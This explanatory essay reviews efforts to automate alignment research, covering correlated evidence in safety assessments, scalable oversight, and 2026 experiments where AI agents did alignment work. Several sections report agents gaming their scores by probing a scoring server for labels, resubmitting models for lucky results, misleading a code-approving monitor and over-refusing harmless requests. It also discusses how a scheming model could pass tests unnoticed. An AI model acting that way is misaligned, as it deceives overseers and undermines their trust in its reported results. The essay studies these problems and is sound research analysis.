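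Managers routinely benefit from work they could not have done themselves, which answers the simplest objection to automated research, that people can never do so. Organisations also function even though employees flatter their bosses, exaggerate their results and prepare for interviews. Developers have some advantages over managers, since they can rerun an AI on the same task many times, examine its internal activity and retrain it.

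But a manager hiring a researcher more capable than themselves can rely on more than reading the work. The researcher has a record with other employers, and colleagues with different training can point out mistakes. If the manager still chooses badly, the damage is usually limited to one job. A company that deploys a new agent in effect hires thousands of copies of one researcher, often to check each other's work, after training that researcher to please the people hiring it. The comparison with hiring works best for tasks where results eventually expose a bad hire, and is much less useful for judging whether the next system is safe.

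### Why trial and error is dangerous here

Most sciences rely on self-correction, which works well in physics, where people can test most claims, and less well in psychology, where many published findings have failed to replicate. Cold Takes' *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* uses car safety as an example of what its writer wishes AI safety research could be like. Engineers crash-test cars, and drivers try new models on quiet roads. If they miss a fault, a few accidents follow, and then the manufacturer recalls the car.

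In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, written in 2026 for colleagues at the AI Security Institute, Charlie Griffin explains the difference as a trade-off between direct and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to a patient tests it directly but may kill the patient, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but the result may not carry over to people.

Capabilities research has useful tests between these extremes. A company could train an AI to increase the value of a pretend trading account, then a real account, then a whole business. Each test is more direct than the last and makes mistakes more expensive, but the company could survive several mistakes. The direct test of a superintelligence's alignment is to deploy it and see whether it causes a catastrophe. Griffin adds that training for profit might well produce a misaligned system, and he claims only that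 the feedback itself is fairly safe.

This further weakens the comfort Carlsmith takes from the trouble capabilities researchers also have in judging AI work. They can drop a poor idea for improving a model when it eventually leads to a poor benchmark score, but the flaws in an argument that a model is safe may not show up until the model does serious harm.

How much this matters depends partly on how smoothly AI advances, which Griffin lists as a point of disagreement. If each system is only slightly more capable than the last, mistakes about one may cause small harms that warn developers before they build the next. So far, developers have learned of their mistakes about real systems without a catastrophe, which is consistent with this. But Irving expects a sharp change when systems pass human level, because all the existing evidence comes from below it. Even with smooth progress, some system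 will be the first that could cause a catastrophe. Tests on earlier systems reveal more about how it will behave if those systems are only slightly less capable, but they cannot show this fully.

### Ten reassuring papers

An assessment can go badly wrong even if every study behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that produces ten papers, each providing evidence that the next agent is not scheming.

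Suppose the developer starts with a 20 per cent probability that the next model is scheming, or odds of 1 to 4. Each paper reports a test that gives a reassuring result 80 per cent of the time if the model is not scheming and 40 per cent of the time if it is. A reassuring result is therefore twice as likely from a model that is not scheming, and it halves the odds of scheming. If all ten results are reassuring and independent, the odds become

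1 : (4 × 2¹⁰) = 1 : 4,096,

which is a probability of about 0.02 per cent.

Now suppose all ten papers rely on one assumption. In the paper's example, this is a particular theory of why AI assistants behave as they do. Let there be a 30 per cent chance that the assumption is false, whether or not the model is scheming. If it is false, the tests cannot tell the two kinds of model apart, and each gives a reassuring result 80 per cent of the time either way. Ten reassuring results from a scheming model are then

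0.7 / 1,024 + 0.3 ≈ 0.30

times as likely as from one that is not scheming. The odds fall only from 0.25 to about 0.075, which is a probability of 7 per cent. That is nearly 300 times the figure the developer would get by treating the papers as independent. In the earlier example with five generations, a developer could accept a misjudgement risk of about 3 per cent at each one, so it would go ahead on the lower figure and stop on the higher one.

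The table shows that writing more papers hardly helps. Its last column is more pessimistic and supposes that, if the assumption is false, the tests will always give a reassuring result, whether or not the model is safe.

| Number of papers, all reassuring | Probability of scheming if the papers are independent | With a 30% chance of a false shared assumption | The same, if false means every result is reassuring |
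|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 14% | 14% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 7.4% | 13% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 7.0% | 17% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 7.0% | 20% |

In the last column, more reassuring results eventually make the developer less confident that the model is safe. Sound tests would sometimes raise a false alarm about a safe model, and all ten would be reassuring only about 11 per cent of the time. An unbroken run of reassuring results therefore suggests that the tests cannot raise an alarm. Eight reassuring results and two alarming ones would bring the probability of scheming below 1 per cent, because the two alarms would show that the tests can work.

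Checking the assumption helps far more than adding papers. In the 7 per cent case, a study that cut the chance of a false assumption from 30 per cent to 3 per cent would lower the probability of scheming to about 0.8 per cent. But someone first has to notice that the papers share the assumption. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks priced bundles of mortgages using data from years when American house prices had mostly risen. When prices fell across the country, loans that banks had modelled as largely separate risks defaulted together.

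Some connections between papers are easy to find, such as a shared technique, but others can appear suddenly. If a new model learns to influence its own training, every paper that treated this as impossible becomes unreliable at once. Safety engineers draw networks showing how pieces of evidence depend on one another. Bowkis and colleagues think this could help, but a network can include only the connections that someone has thought of. Choosing a few key papers would simplify the connections, but the assessment would then depend on the judgement of the person or AI that chose them.

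The same arithmetic applies to safeguards. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten safeguards that each fail 10 per cent of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if the failures are independent, but 10 per cent of the time if they are perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai compare seven alignment techniques with seven ways they might fail, and tentatively conclude that the techniques share many weaknesses. For example, a sudden jump in capabilities could defeat several of them at once. Their comparison rests on reasoning about the techniques, not on measured failure rates.

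People may avoid false confidence by giving AI research less weight if they know it contains errors they cannot find. They might treat a million AI-written papers as equal to a few thousand human ones. Bad research would then mainly waste effort, and developers' beliefs about the risk would change little. This is a good reply to the claim that AI research will necessarily mislead people, but discounting the research also reduces the benefit that was supposed to justify building the near-dangerous system.

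The discount also has to be about right. In the example, a developer that estimates a 10 per cent chance that an assumption is false gets a probability of scheming of about 2.5 per cent, while one that estimates a 50 per cent chance gets about 11 per cent. Choosing between those two estimates is itself a hard-to-check task.

### Training for work that people cannot check

If people cannot judge the most important work, rewarding agents for work that people approve of is not enough. Bowkis and colleagues see two main alternatives and do not think either is ready.

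Developers could train agents on tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over to tasks that people can't. For example, they could train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it would then be good at designing new experiments that reveal dishonesty. The tasks seem related, and predicting the results well might require understanding why models lie. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty reliably, the agent may only learn to predict flawed tests. Developers would also face the scoring problem in Carlsmith's plan, since nobody has the right answers for the new experiments.

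AI has become good at some fuzzy work, such as writing prose, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that this is limited reassurance. People are fairly good judges of writing, so developers could train for it directly. Irving expects companies to keep extending AI into fuzzier tasks by collecting more data, but he doubts that good conduct will extend as reliably. He told 80,000 Hours about Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from around 2022, which had learned to avoid racist remarks when answering factual questions. After the team trained it to write poetry as well, it readily wrote racist poems. Sparrow is only one old chatbot, and more capable models may generalise better, but it shows that good behaviour learned on one task can fail to carry over to another.

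The paper's other alternative is scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone. People might divide a difficult question into easier ones, or listen to two AI systems debate it. In a debate, the judge may need to settle only one disputed step to see whether an argument fails.

Experiments with human debaters at OpenAI exposed a weakness in this idea. As Irving described them, the debaters argued over physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answers. Some won with long, complicated arguments that were false but contained no flaw that either debater could find. The honest debater might sense that something was wrong, but the other could demand that they point to the exact mistake. The researchers had fixed earlier problems but did not find a good solution to this one. Irving thinks the same difficulty could affect any form of scalable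 oversight once the work goes beyond what people can reliably judge. He also said that current models can manage only a couple of turns of debate before their accuracy declines, so researchers can learn little from them about long debates between much stronger systems.

Dividing up a safety assessment brings two further problems. First, some of the smaller questions remain hard to check, such as how far results from an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model apply to the next agent. Dividing the work still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues say that nobody knows how often this is true of alignment research. Second, people must combine the answers. This is easy for a logical argument, which fails if any necessary step fails. But a safety assessment combines probabilities that may depend on one another, so the problem of the ten papers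 returns even if people judge every part correctly.

Researchers can at least test these methods where someone knows the answer. They could ask non-experts to use AI help to judge work, then compare their verdicts with experts' verdicts. They could also give agents research problems that scientists solved after the agents' training data ended. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest that one team could have an AI hide errors in a collection of papers while another team tries to find them.

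Despite the unsolved problems, Irving and his co-author Jacob Pfau are pursuing automated research. In June 2026 they and others launched Resolution, a nonprofit that plans to use large numbers of AI agents on alignment theory as well as experiments. Proofs and experiments tend to go wrong in different ways, so requiring support from both should remove more false progress than repeating either. Computers can also check formal proofs, which makes proof work easier to automate. But people must decide whether a theorem describes the real system, and Resolution expects its theories to be simplified descriptions. Its founders say they are not confident automation will work in time, even if the AI agents don't scheme.

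### Whether safety work only postpones failure

Safety work might also do harm by succeeding for a while. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) imagine a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be kinder to refuse, because the chalk would only help her climb higher before she falls.

The three philosophers construct a parallel argument about AI. They assume that AI will eventually cause a major failure, defined as one directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. They expect this first failure to be worse the more powerful AI is when it happens. Safety measures delay the failure until AI is more powerful so, on this argument, people should not provide them. They do not apply the argument to ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because sterilising does not help the instruments become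 more dangerous.

They also consider using AI's growing abilities to improve safety, which is close to the plan for automated alignment research. They answer that harm has the advantage because, unlike safety, it doesn't require precision. Even if the two stay evenly matched on average, harm will sometimes get ahead, and the later this happens, the worse it will be.

The assumption that failure is certain is doubtful. If every generation of AI carries a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, a catastrophe becomes almost certain over enough generations. But if the risk starts at 5 per cent and halves with each generation, the total risk over all generations stays below 10 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues would reply that each further improvement is harder, because safety always depends on fallible people and equipment. This casts doubt on whether the risk can keep halving, but it does not make failure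 certain. Developers could also stop before the risk became too high.

However, the argument does not need certainty. Suppose an early failure would kill 10,000 people and prevent a later one that would kill a billion. Avoiding the early failure would save lives on average only if the later one had less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening. This result depends heavily on the early failure preventing the later one. If companies carried on after a small disaster, giving up safety work would add that disaster without averting the large one. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which someone can save a village from a terrorist but not the town and city that the terrorist will attack next. Saving the village means that the first successful attack is larger, but it is plainly right. They accept that the argument becomes complicated if a catastrophe will happen anyway.

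Safety measures also differ in whether they help AI to advance. The philosophers allow that handholds on the cliff might be worth providing, since they help the climber go higher but also let her slow a fall, and better containment could do the same for AI. A reliable assessment can also lead a developer to stop, which prevents the first failure from happening at a higher level of power. The argument is most convincing against work that makes current systems safe enough to sell, or to use in building their successors, without showing that the same methods will work on those successors. Wrongly judging a system safe has the same effect. In the chain that Bowkis and colleagues describe, every favourable assessment leads to a more capable agent. The chain is therefore safer than giving up the work only if it also produces unfavourable assessments when it should, and developers act on them.

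## Experiments in which AI agents did alignment research

In April and August 2026, Anthropic reported two experiments in which teams of AI agents worked on alignment problems for days with little human help. The agents proposed ideas, wrote code, trained models and decided what to try next. In both experiments, they scored higher than experienced human researchers. Every attempt received a numerical score, so the experiments test the first stage of Carlsmith's plan, in which AI does empirical research that people can check.

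### A weak model teaching a stronger one

The April experiment was about weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to train AI systems more capable than themselves, using feedback that is sometimes wrong. To imitate this situation, researchers train a large model, the student, on labels from a smaller model, the teacher, which makes many mistakes. The aim is for the student to end up much better than the teacher.

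Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a student about eight times the size of its teacher. Its main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (student's best accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

The student's best accuracy is its accuracy after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and the student could reach 80 per cent with correct labels. If the student reaches 76 per cent after training on the teacher's faulty labels, it has recovered 16 points of the 20-point gap, a PGR of 0.8.

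Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. They then gave the problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own workspace, and all nine shared their findings and code. The agents could not see the correct labels, but they could send predictions to a separate server, which returned a PGR. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, they reached a PGR of 0.97. The experiment cost about $18,000, or $22 for each hour an agent worked.

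The two researchers had less time and a narrower task than the agents. If they worked eight-hour days for a week, they put in about 110 hours between them. They were tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents also started with the researchers' code. With 800 hours and the same freedom, people might have scored well above 0.23.

One of the agents' methods shows the kind of work they did. It corrects the teacher's labels by consulting the student's own opinion:

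1. Before any training, ask the student which reply in each pair is better. Ask several times, with different wording and with the replies in both orders, and record how strongly it leans each way.
2. Estimate how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of example, using its confidence and how often it agrees with the student.
3. Combine the student's opinion with the teacher's label to get a probability that each reply is the better one.
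4. Train the student on these probabilities. Then use the trained student's opinions to correct the labels again, and repeat.

Suppose the student gives reply B an 80 per cent chance of being better, while the teacher chooses A. If the teacher is right only 60 per cent of the time on such examples, combining the two judgements still gives B about a 73 per cent chance of being better. If the teacher is right 95 per cent of the time, A has about an 83 per cent chance. The student therefore learns from the teacher mainly where the teacher is reliable. This method reached a PGR of 0.78.

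Wen and colleagues could understand and check the agents' methods in far less time than it would have taken to invent them. This supports co-author Leike's view that evaluating an idea is often easier than producing one. But the team expects agents to produce methods that are harder to check if developers reward only results.

### How much of the gain carried over

The score of 0.97 probably overstates how good the best method was. The agents could submit predictions without limit, so they were in effect choosing methods by their scores on the final test. In an extreme case, an agent trained many versions of a model that differed only by chance, kept the one with the best score, and used it to train the next generation.

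Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the experiment, reports a fairer test, in which two of the methods were applied to new tasks. The best method scored 0.94 when the student judged answers to mathematics problems and 0.47 when it judged computer code. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse than its teacher on code. It relied heavily on the student's judgments from before training, which were much less accurate on code.

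The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model far larger than the student, using Anthropic's own training systems. It improved the result by 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from noise. The technical report identifies the method as the label-correcting one described above, which had scored 0.78, and does not mention a trial of the best method on a commercial model. But The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported the result as a failure of the winning method, and Anthropic's shorter account also calls the method tested the agents' most effective.

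Wen and colleagues attribute the weak result to how they asked Sonnet 4 for its opinions. They had it choose A or B without reasoning first, and its preferences were too weak to correct many labels. A better way of asking might help, but they still think the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data used to develop them.

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked. They also extracted correct labels from the scoring server by changing their prediction on one example at a time and checking whether the score rose. Because each example had only two possible labels, this revealed the correct one.

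The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions worked only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Some shortcuts passed the tests meant to expose them, because the same patterns appeared in the separate test data. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected and concluded that people must inspect automated researchers' methods as well as their results.

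### Ten known kinds of misbehaviour

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents a broader job in August, covering ten alignment failures that researchers already knew how to test for. These included deception, invasion of privacy, reward hacking, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

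For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Other agents first surveyed the published research for them. Each agent proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. Once an AI monitor had approved the code, the agent trained a small model for about half an hour and submitted it for scoring. The agents could not use the test questions or copy answers from a more capable model. Because they submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions, they also could not extract correct answers as the April agents had.

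Each failure had three to five benchmarks. On each one, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The researchers combined these shares using a geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n shares. If a method closes 80 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 per cent on a third, the ordinary average is 57 per cent but the geometric mean is 40 per cent. A method that closes none of the gap on one benchmark scores zero overall. This rewards agents for fixing the general problem instead of doing very well on one test of it.

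The agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had not seen. The methods worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger than the ones the agents had trained. They also reduced misbehaviour in nearly all the audits the researchers ran with Petri, a tool in which an AI model invents situations to provoke bad behaviour and grades the response. These results are stronger evidence than the April experiment's that the methods generalise.

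However, instruction-following got worse for all ten of the reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for half of them. Any one of these falls could be chance, but chance is a hard way to explain all ten. The researchers rejected any method that clearly reduced general knowledge, school mathematics or the ability to follow detailed instructions, but the tests were so small that they would reliably catch only falls of at least roughly 11 to 13 points. Anthropic wrote in its summary that the fixes worked without degrading capabilities, whereas the paper claims only that they "largely" preserved them.

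The researchers also used an AI monitor to look for cheating after each run. It read the records of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' written reasoning, and found cheating in 39 (2.4 per cent). In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted essentially the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, agents imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or tried to mislead the monitor that approved their code. One agent planned to defend a banned method by varying its wording enough to make it look general. None of the methods the researchers reported came from a flagged attempt.

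The rate covers only cheating that the monitor recognised. The monitor was the same model as the agents, so it may have shared their blind spots. It also depended partly on agents writing down what they were doing. Chen and colleagues note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. A more determined agent could tamper with the scoring or report runs selectively, and would probably be harder to catch.

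### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. The researchers had an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They submitted 30 ideas and could spend up to eight hours on each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures, taking an average of 6.4 hours.

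Unlike the agents, the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability check. Had the researchers seen those results, they could have reduced the amount of training and tried again, as an agent could. On the other four failures, the agents needed 8.6 hours on average to overtake the best human idea. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the results as a direct comparison between agents and humans.

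The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored attempts, so it includes some luck. If 150 methods were equally good and measurement error typically moved each score by 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high. The results on unseen benchmarks show that the improvements were real, but the size of the lead over people is less certain.

In its most striking comparison, on deception, Anthropic's summary reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and human researchers closed 20 per cent. The agents' figure is an average of their final results across several runs, while the human figure is an average of the human proposals, good and bad. The agents' best method was only about 20 per cent better than the best human proposal.

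Those two proposals also had the same central idea. Each took the small model's own honest answers to neutral questions and trained it to give the same answers under pressure, for example when a user offered a tip for the answer they wanted. The agents added pairs of examples that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. To do well on both, the model had to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything it was told. This was a useful refinement of an approach that people had already published.

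For a developer, the cost may matter more than whether agents or people did better. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the computers that trained the models, while they paid the human researchers $150 an hour. They suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine the results. Because people and agents worked separately, the experiments do not show how much faster a team working this way would be.

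### Whether human directions helped

The results of the two experiments appear to conflict on whether agents benefit from human guidance. In April, the researchers gave each of the nine agents a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as looking at the student's internal workings or at which training examples to emphasise. A second team of nine agents, given no starting points, soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times as high as the two researchers.

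In August, the researchers gave agents one of the 30 human proposals to develop and compared these runs with 30 in which agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. On jailbreaks, they also tested teams of five agents given five different human proposals. These teams began with a wider range of ideas, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 attempts, and they finished no better than the others.

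| Experiment | What the agents received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April | A different vague direction for each agent | Much better than no directions |
| April, early trials | A fixed sequence of research steps | Worse than letting agents choose their own steps |
| April, early trials | Specific ideas that Claude had written in advance | Much worse than vague directions |
| August | One detailed human proposal to start from | About the same as no proposal |
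| August, jailbreaks only | A different human proposal for each agent | No better than one shared proposal or none |

Detailed instructions did not help in either experiment. Sending agents in different directions helped in April, and this may matter more when nobody knows which approach will work. Published research already offered strong methods for the August failures, and the agents quickly converged on them. On sycophancy, for example, 98 per cent of their proposals used one published technique. The August agents were also a newer model, which may explain the difference instead. No experiment has separated these explanations, and the main April comparison involved only one team of each kind.

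Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need research guidance from experienced people. Their results support a narrower claim, that the August agents worked without a new idea from a researcher but still relied on a great deal of earlier human work. Every agent could read a survey of the human literature before it started, and people had chosen the ten failures, the benchmarks and the rules. When the researchers removed the survey in one trial on sycophancy, the best score fell from 29 to 21 per cent of the gap, although repeated runs of the same setup varied by more than this.

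### Better scores and safer behaviour

The agents worked to raise a score, so the usefulness of their research depends on how well that score measures safe behaviour. To test the effect of too narrow a measure, Chen and colleagues had a team of agents work on hidden instructions using only one benchmark. The team's best method closed 71 per cent of the gap on that benchmark but only 2 per cent on a second benchmark for the same failure, and it made the model worse on a third. Three larger teams each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark. Each raised its own score considerably, but results on the other tests barely improved on average.

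Using several benchmarks worked better, but a higher combined score still did not always mean safer behaviour. The Petri audits grade misbehaviour from 1 to 10, with 1 the safest. The winning method lowered the deception score from the untrained model's 7.5 to 5.7. That is only 28 per cent of the way to the safest grade, although the method had closed about 82 per cent of the gap on the benchmarks. A method ranked in the middle of the agents' results did just as well in the audit, at 5.4. The winning method improved the score for hidden instructions far more, from 8.7 to 2.1, but a mid-ranked method reached 2.5.

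The second half of the agents' improvement on the benchmarks therefore produced little or no extra safety that the audit could detect. Chen and colleagues suggest that there may be nothing more to learn from the benchmarks, that the small models may have reached their limit, or that safety may still be improving too slowly to show up. They checked only two failures, so the result may not hold for the others.

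Agents can also raise a safety score by making a model less helpful. In two further runs, twelve agents at a time spent a week reducing ten kinds of harmful behaviour in models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters. For the smaller model, the best method the researchers accepted scored 22 out of 100. They rejected the highest-scoring method, which reached 48, because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests. Of the 73 methods they rejected in this run, 69 had this fault. For the larger model, every rejected method that outscored the best accepted one also had this fault.

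The researchers had added a check for needless refusals because they expected this shortcut. In April they had not expected any of the agents' tricks. A developer using agents on a new problem can block the shortcuts it anticipates, but it may mistake the ones it doesn't anticipate for progress.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the first version of the August paper, stated that an objective benchmark, "not a fallible human", would determine whether a fix worked. A later version drops "reliably" from the title, limits the claim to well-characterised failures, and calls the benchmarks "pre-specified" instead of objective. The new wording is more accurate because fallible people still choose the benchmarks and decide what counts as passing.

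### A weaker model training a stronger one

Chen and colleagues also ran a trial closer to the chain of agents that Bowkis and colleagues describe, in which each generation helps to align the next. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve the behaviour of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This version had been through some initial safety training but not most of Anthropic's usual programme. Sonnet 5 could write training examples but not invent new training methods.

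In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 examples and closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72 per cent for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. Anthropic called this solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure. The comparison favours Sonnet 5's solution, because Sonnet 5 worked on only ten failures, while the normal procedure has to prepare a model for everything its users might do. Chen and colleagues caution that the result does not directly apply to overall alignment.

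This trial also had a weaker test than the main experiment, in which the agents trained against benchmarks and the researchers held back the Petri audits as a separate check. Sonnet 5 trained against the audits themselves, and the 65 per cent is its score on them. Its solution may therefore have fixed the underlying behaviour, or only the behaviour that this kind of audit brings out. The researchers also did not test whether further training on other tasks would undo the improvement.

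None of the ten failures was scheming, which an overall safety assessment would need to rule out. A scheming model that recognised the tests could do well on all ten. The researchers rejected solutions that made the model show more signs of knowing it was being tested, but they looked for these signs in the conversation, such as the model remarking that a situation seemed artificial. A model that recognised a test and didn't mention it would pass this check. The experiments therefore show that agents can make progress once people supply a measure, but a better score cannot show that the measure captures alignment.

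### Research questions without a score

Anthropic released the code for both experiments, but no outside team appears to have published a replication of either by early December 2026. The most informative independent work instead tested how agents do when there is no score to raise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that were not yet public. One paper, which bears on alignment, was about the personalities language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was about detecting when new data differs from a model's training data.

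The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as in Anthropic's August experiment. They had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and more money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' two papers as they would submissions to a leading conference. They gave one a 2 out of 6 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired nearly every fault they met, although most of the researchers whom Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed beforehand expected them to get stuck on technical errors. The agents also started with ideas similar to those of the human authors, but they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up on the ambitious ones within ten hours, and then presented weak negative results as findings. One agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five.

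AI reviewers had also warned the agents about their drafts, raising many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims instead of rethinking the experiments. In August, by contrast, an agent that chose a poor method saw a low score and could try another method within the hour. An agent can't tell from a written criticism which faults are fatal, and these agents treated serious and trivial objections much alike.

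Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The agents dropped their impressive early claims when the evidence did not hold up. They may have had less reason to cheat because they had no score to raise, though two projects are too few to establish that. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Another run, with an OpenAI model, failed in much the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment with newer models, which may do better.

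David Africa, who graded the paper on model personalities, had predicted something similar a few months earlier. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (2026), he argued that AI was rapidly taking over the technical work in alignment research. He thought the harder part was turning a vague concern into a precise question and deciding which questions matter, and he did not expect AI to replace human judgement on this within 18 months. His view may have influenced his grading, but the other grader independently gave the paper an even lower score.

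*Aligning Autoresearch* (October 2026) reports that human researchers still played a pivotal role when agents created benchmarks for agents to work on, particularly in coming up with the ideas. It also found that current agents were not good enough at locating reward hacking. This adds to the doubt about relying on an AI monitor to catch cheating, as the August experiment did.

In the earlier break-even example, widening the range of research AI could help with mattered more than speeding up the part it already did well. Anthropic's agents were fast and cheap on problems for which people had already defined a score. For AI to help with a wider range, agents would have to get better at open questions like the two Kirgis and colleagues set, or people would have to find good ways to score more alignment problems.

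## Trials, surveys and output counts: how much faster AI makes researchers

The agents in Anthropic's experiments worked almost alone on problems whose solutions were scored. Most researchers instead give AI parts of their own projects, check the results and decide what to do next. Measuring how much this helps requires comparing what they achieve with what they would have achieved without AI, which has become harder as AI has improved. Most of the evidence is about programmers or the technical staff of AI companies as a whole, and very little is about alignment researchers.

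### The trial that developers no longer wanted to join

The best-known trial is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran in the first half of 2025. METR recruited 16 experienced programmers to do 246 real tasks on large open-source projects, which they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. The developers described each task before the flip, so AI could not look more helpful than it was just because they wrote longer code or split one job into several when using it.

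Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent. They took 19 per cent longer with it, but afterwards believed it had saved them 20 per cent. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40 per cent.

The slowdown result is now out of date. The tools were from early 2025, fewer than half of the developers had used the main one before, and they were working on code they already knew very well. The gap of about 40 percentage points between the developers' estimates of the tools' effect on their speed and the measured effect matters more today, because much of the later evidence consists of people's estimates of their own speed.

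METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the first trial now took 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 per cent less. Neither figure was precise enough to rule out no effect. In February 2026, METR (2026) announced that the data was unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants said they were holding back tasks that they did not want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

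The missing tasks were probably the ones on which AI helped most. Suppose eight of a developer's ten tasks take ten hours each by hand and nine with AI, while the other two take 20 hours each by hand and two with AI. AI would cut the total from 120 hours to 76, or by 37 per cent. If the developer holds back the last two tasks, the trial records a saving of only 10 per cent.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found a hint of this pattern among the tasks that developers did submit. AI saved about 6 per cent of the time overall, but 12 per cent on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially. Developers therefore seem to have had some ability to predict where AI would help, which suggests that it would also have saved more time on the tasks they held back.

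Task times also became harder to record, because some developers ran several agents at once, or worked on something unrelated while an agent was busy, and could not say how long a task had taken. Others never finished the tasks they had to do without AI. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026 and that its figures understate the effect, but it considers the figures only very weak evidence of the effect's size.

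### Faster work and more valuable work

Because trials had become so difficult, METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers, between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked three questions about how much more valuable AI had made their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. One question was how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

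The increase in speed differs from the increase in value because people change what they do when some tasks become faster. METR gives the example of a researcher who has AI build an interactive dashboard for their data, which would have taken a long time by hand but isn't very important to the project.

An invented example shows how far a speedup can exceed the gain in value. Suppose AI cuts the time a researcher needs for an experiment from five days to four. She spends the fifth day having agents build a dashboard that would have taken her ten days by hand. She has done 15 days of manual work in five, so she is three times as fast. But if the dashboard helps the project only as much as two days of her ordinary work, the week's output is worth seven ordinary days, or 1.4 times as much as before. Even though she used her time sensibly, the speedup is more than twice the gain in value. Speed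 can also understate value, when AI lets someone do valuable work that they could not have done at all, but METR expects it to overstate value more often.

The value figures may be too high as well. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group it examined. METR leans towards thinking that they lowered their estimates because they knew about the 2025 trial, though they may have overcorrected or may do different work. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions. It could see public work by two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

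Looking back, respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. At about that time, the developers in METR's first trial were working more slowly with AI but believed they were working faster. The two groups did different work, so both results could be right, but the developers' mistake is a reason to treat the respondents' estimate with caution.

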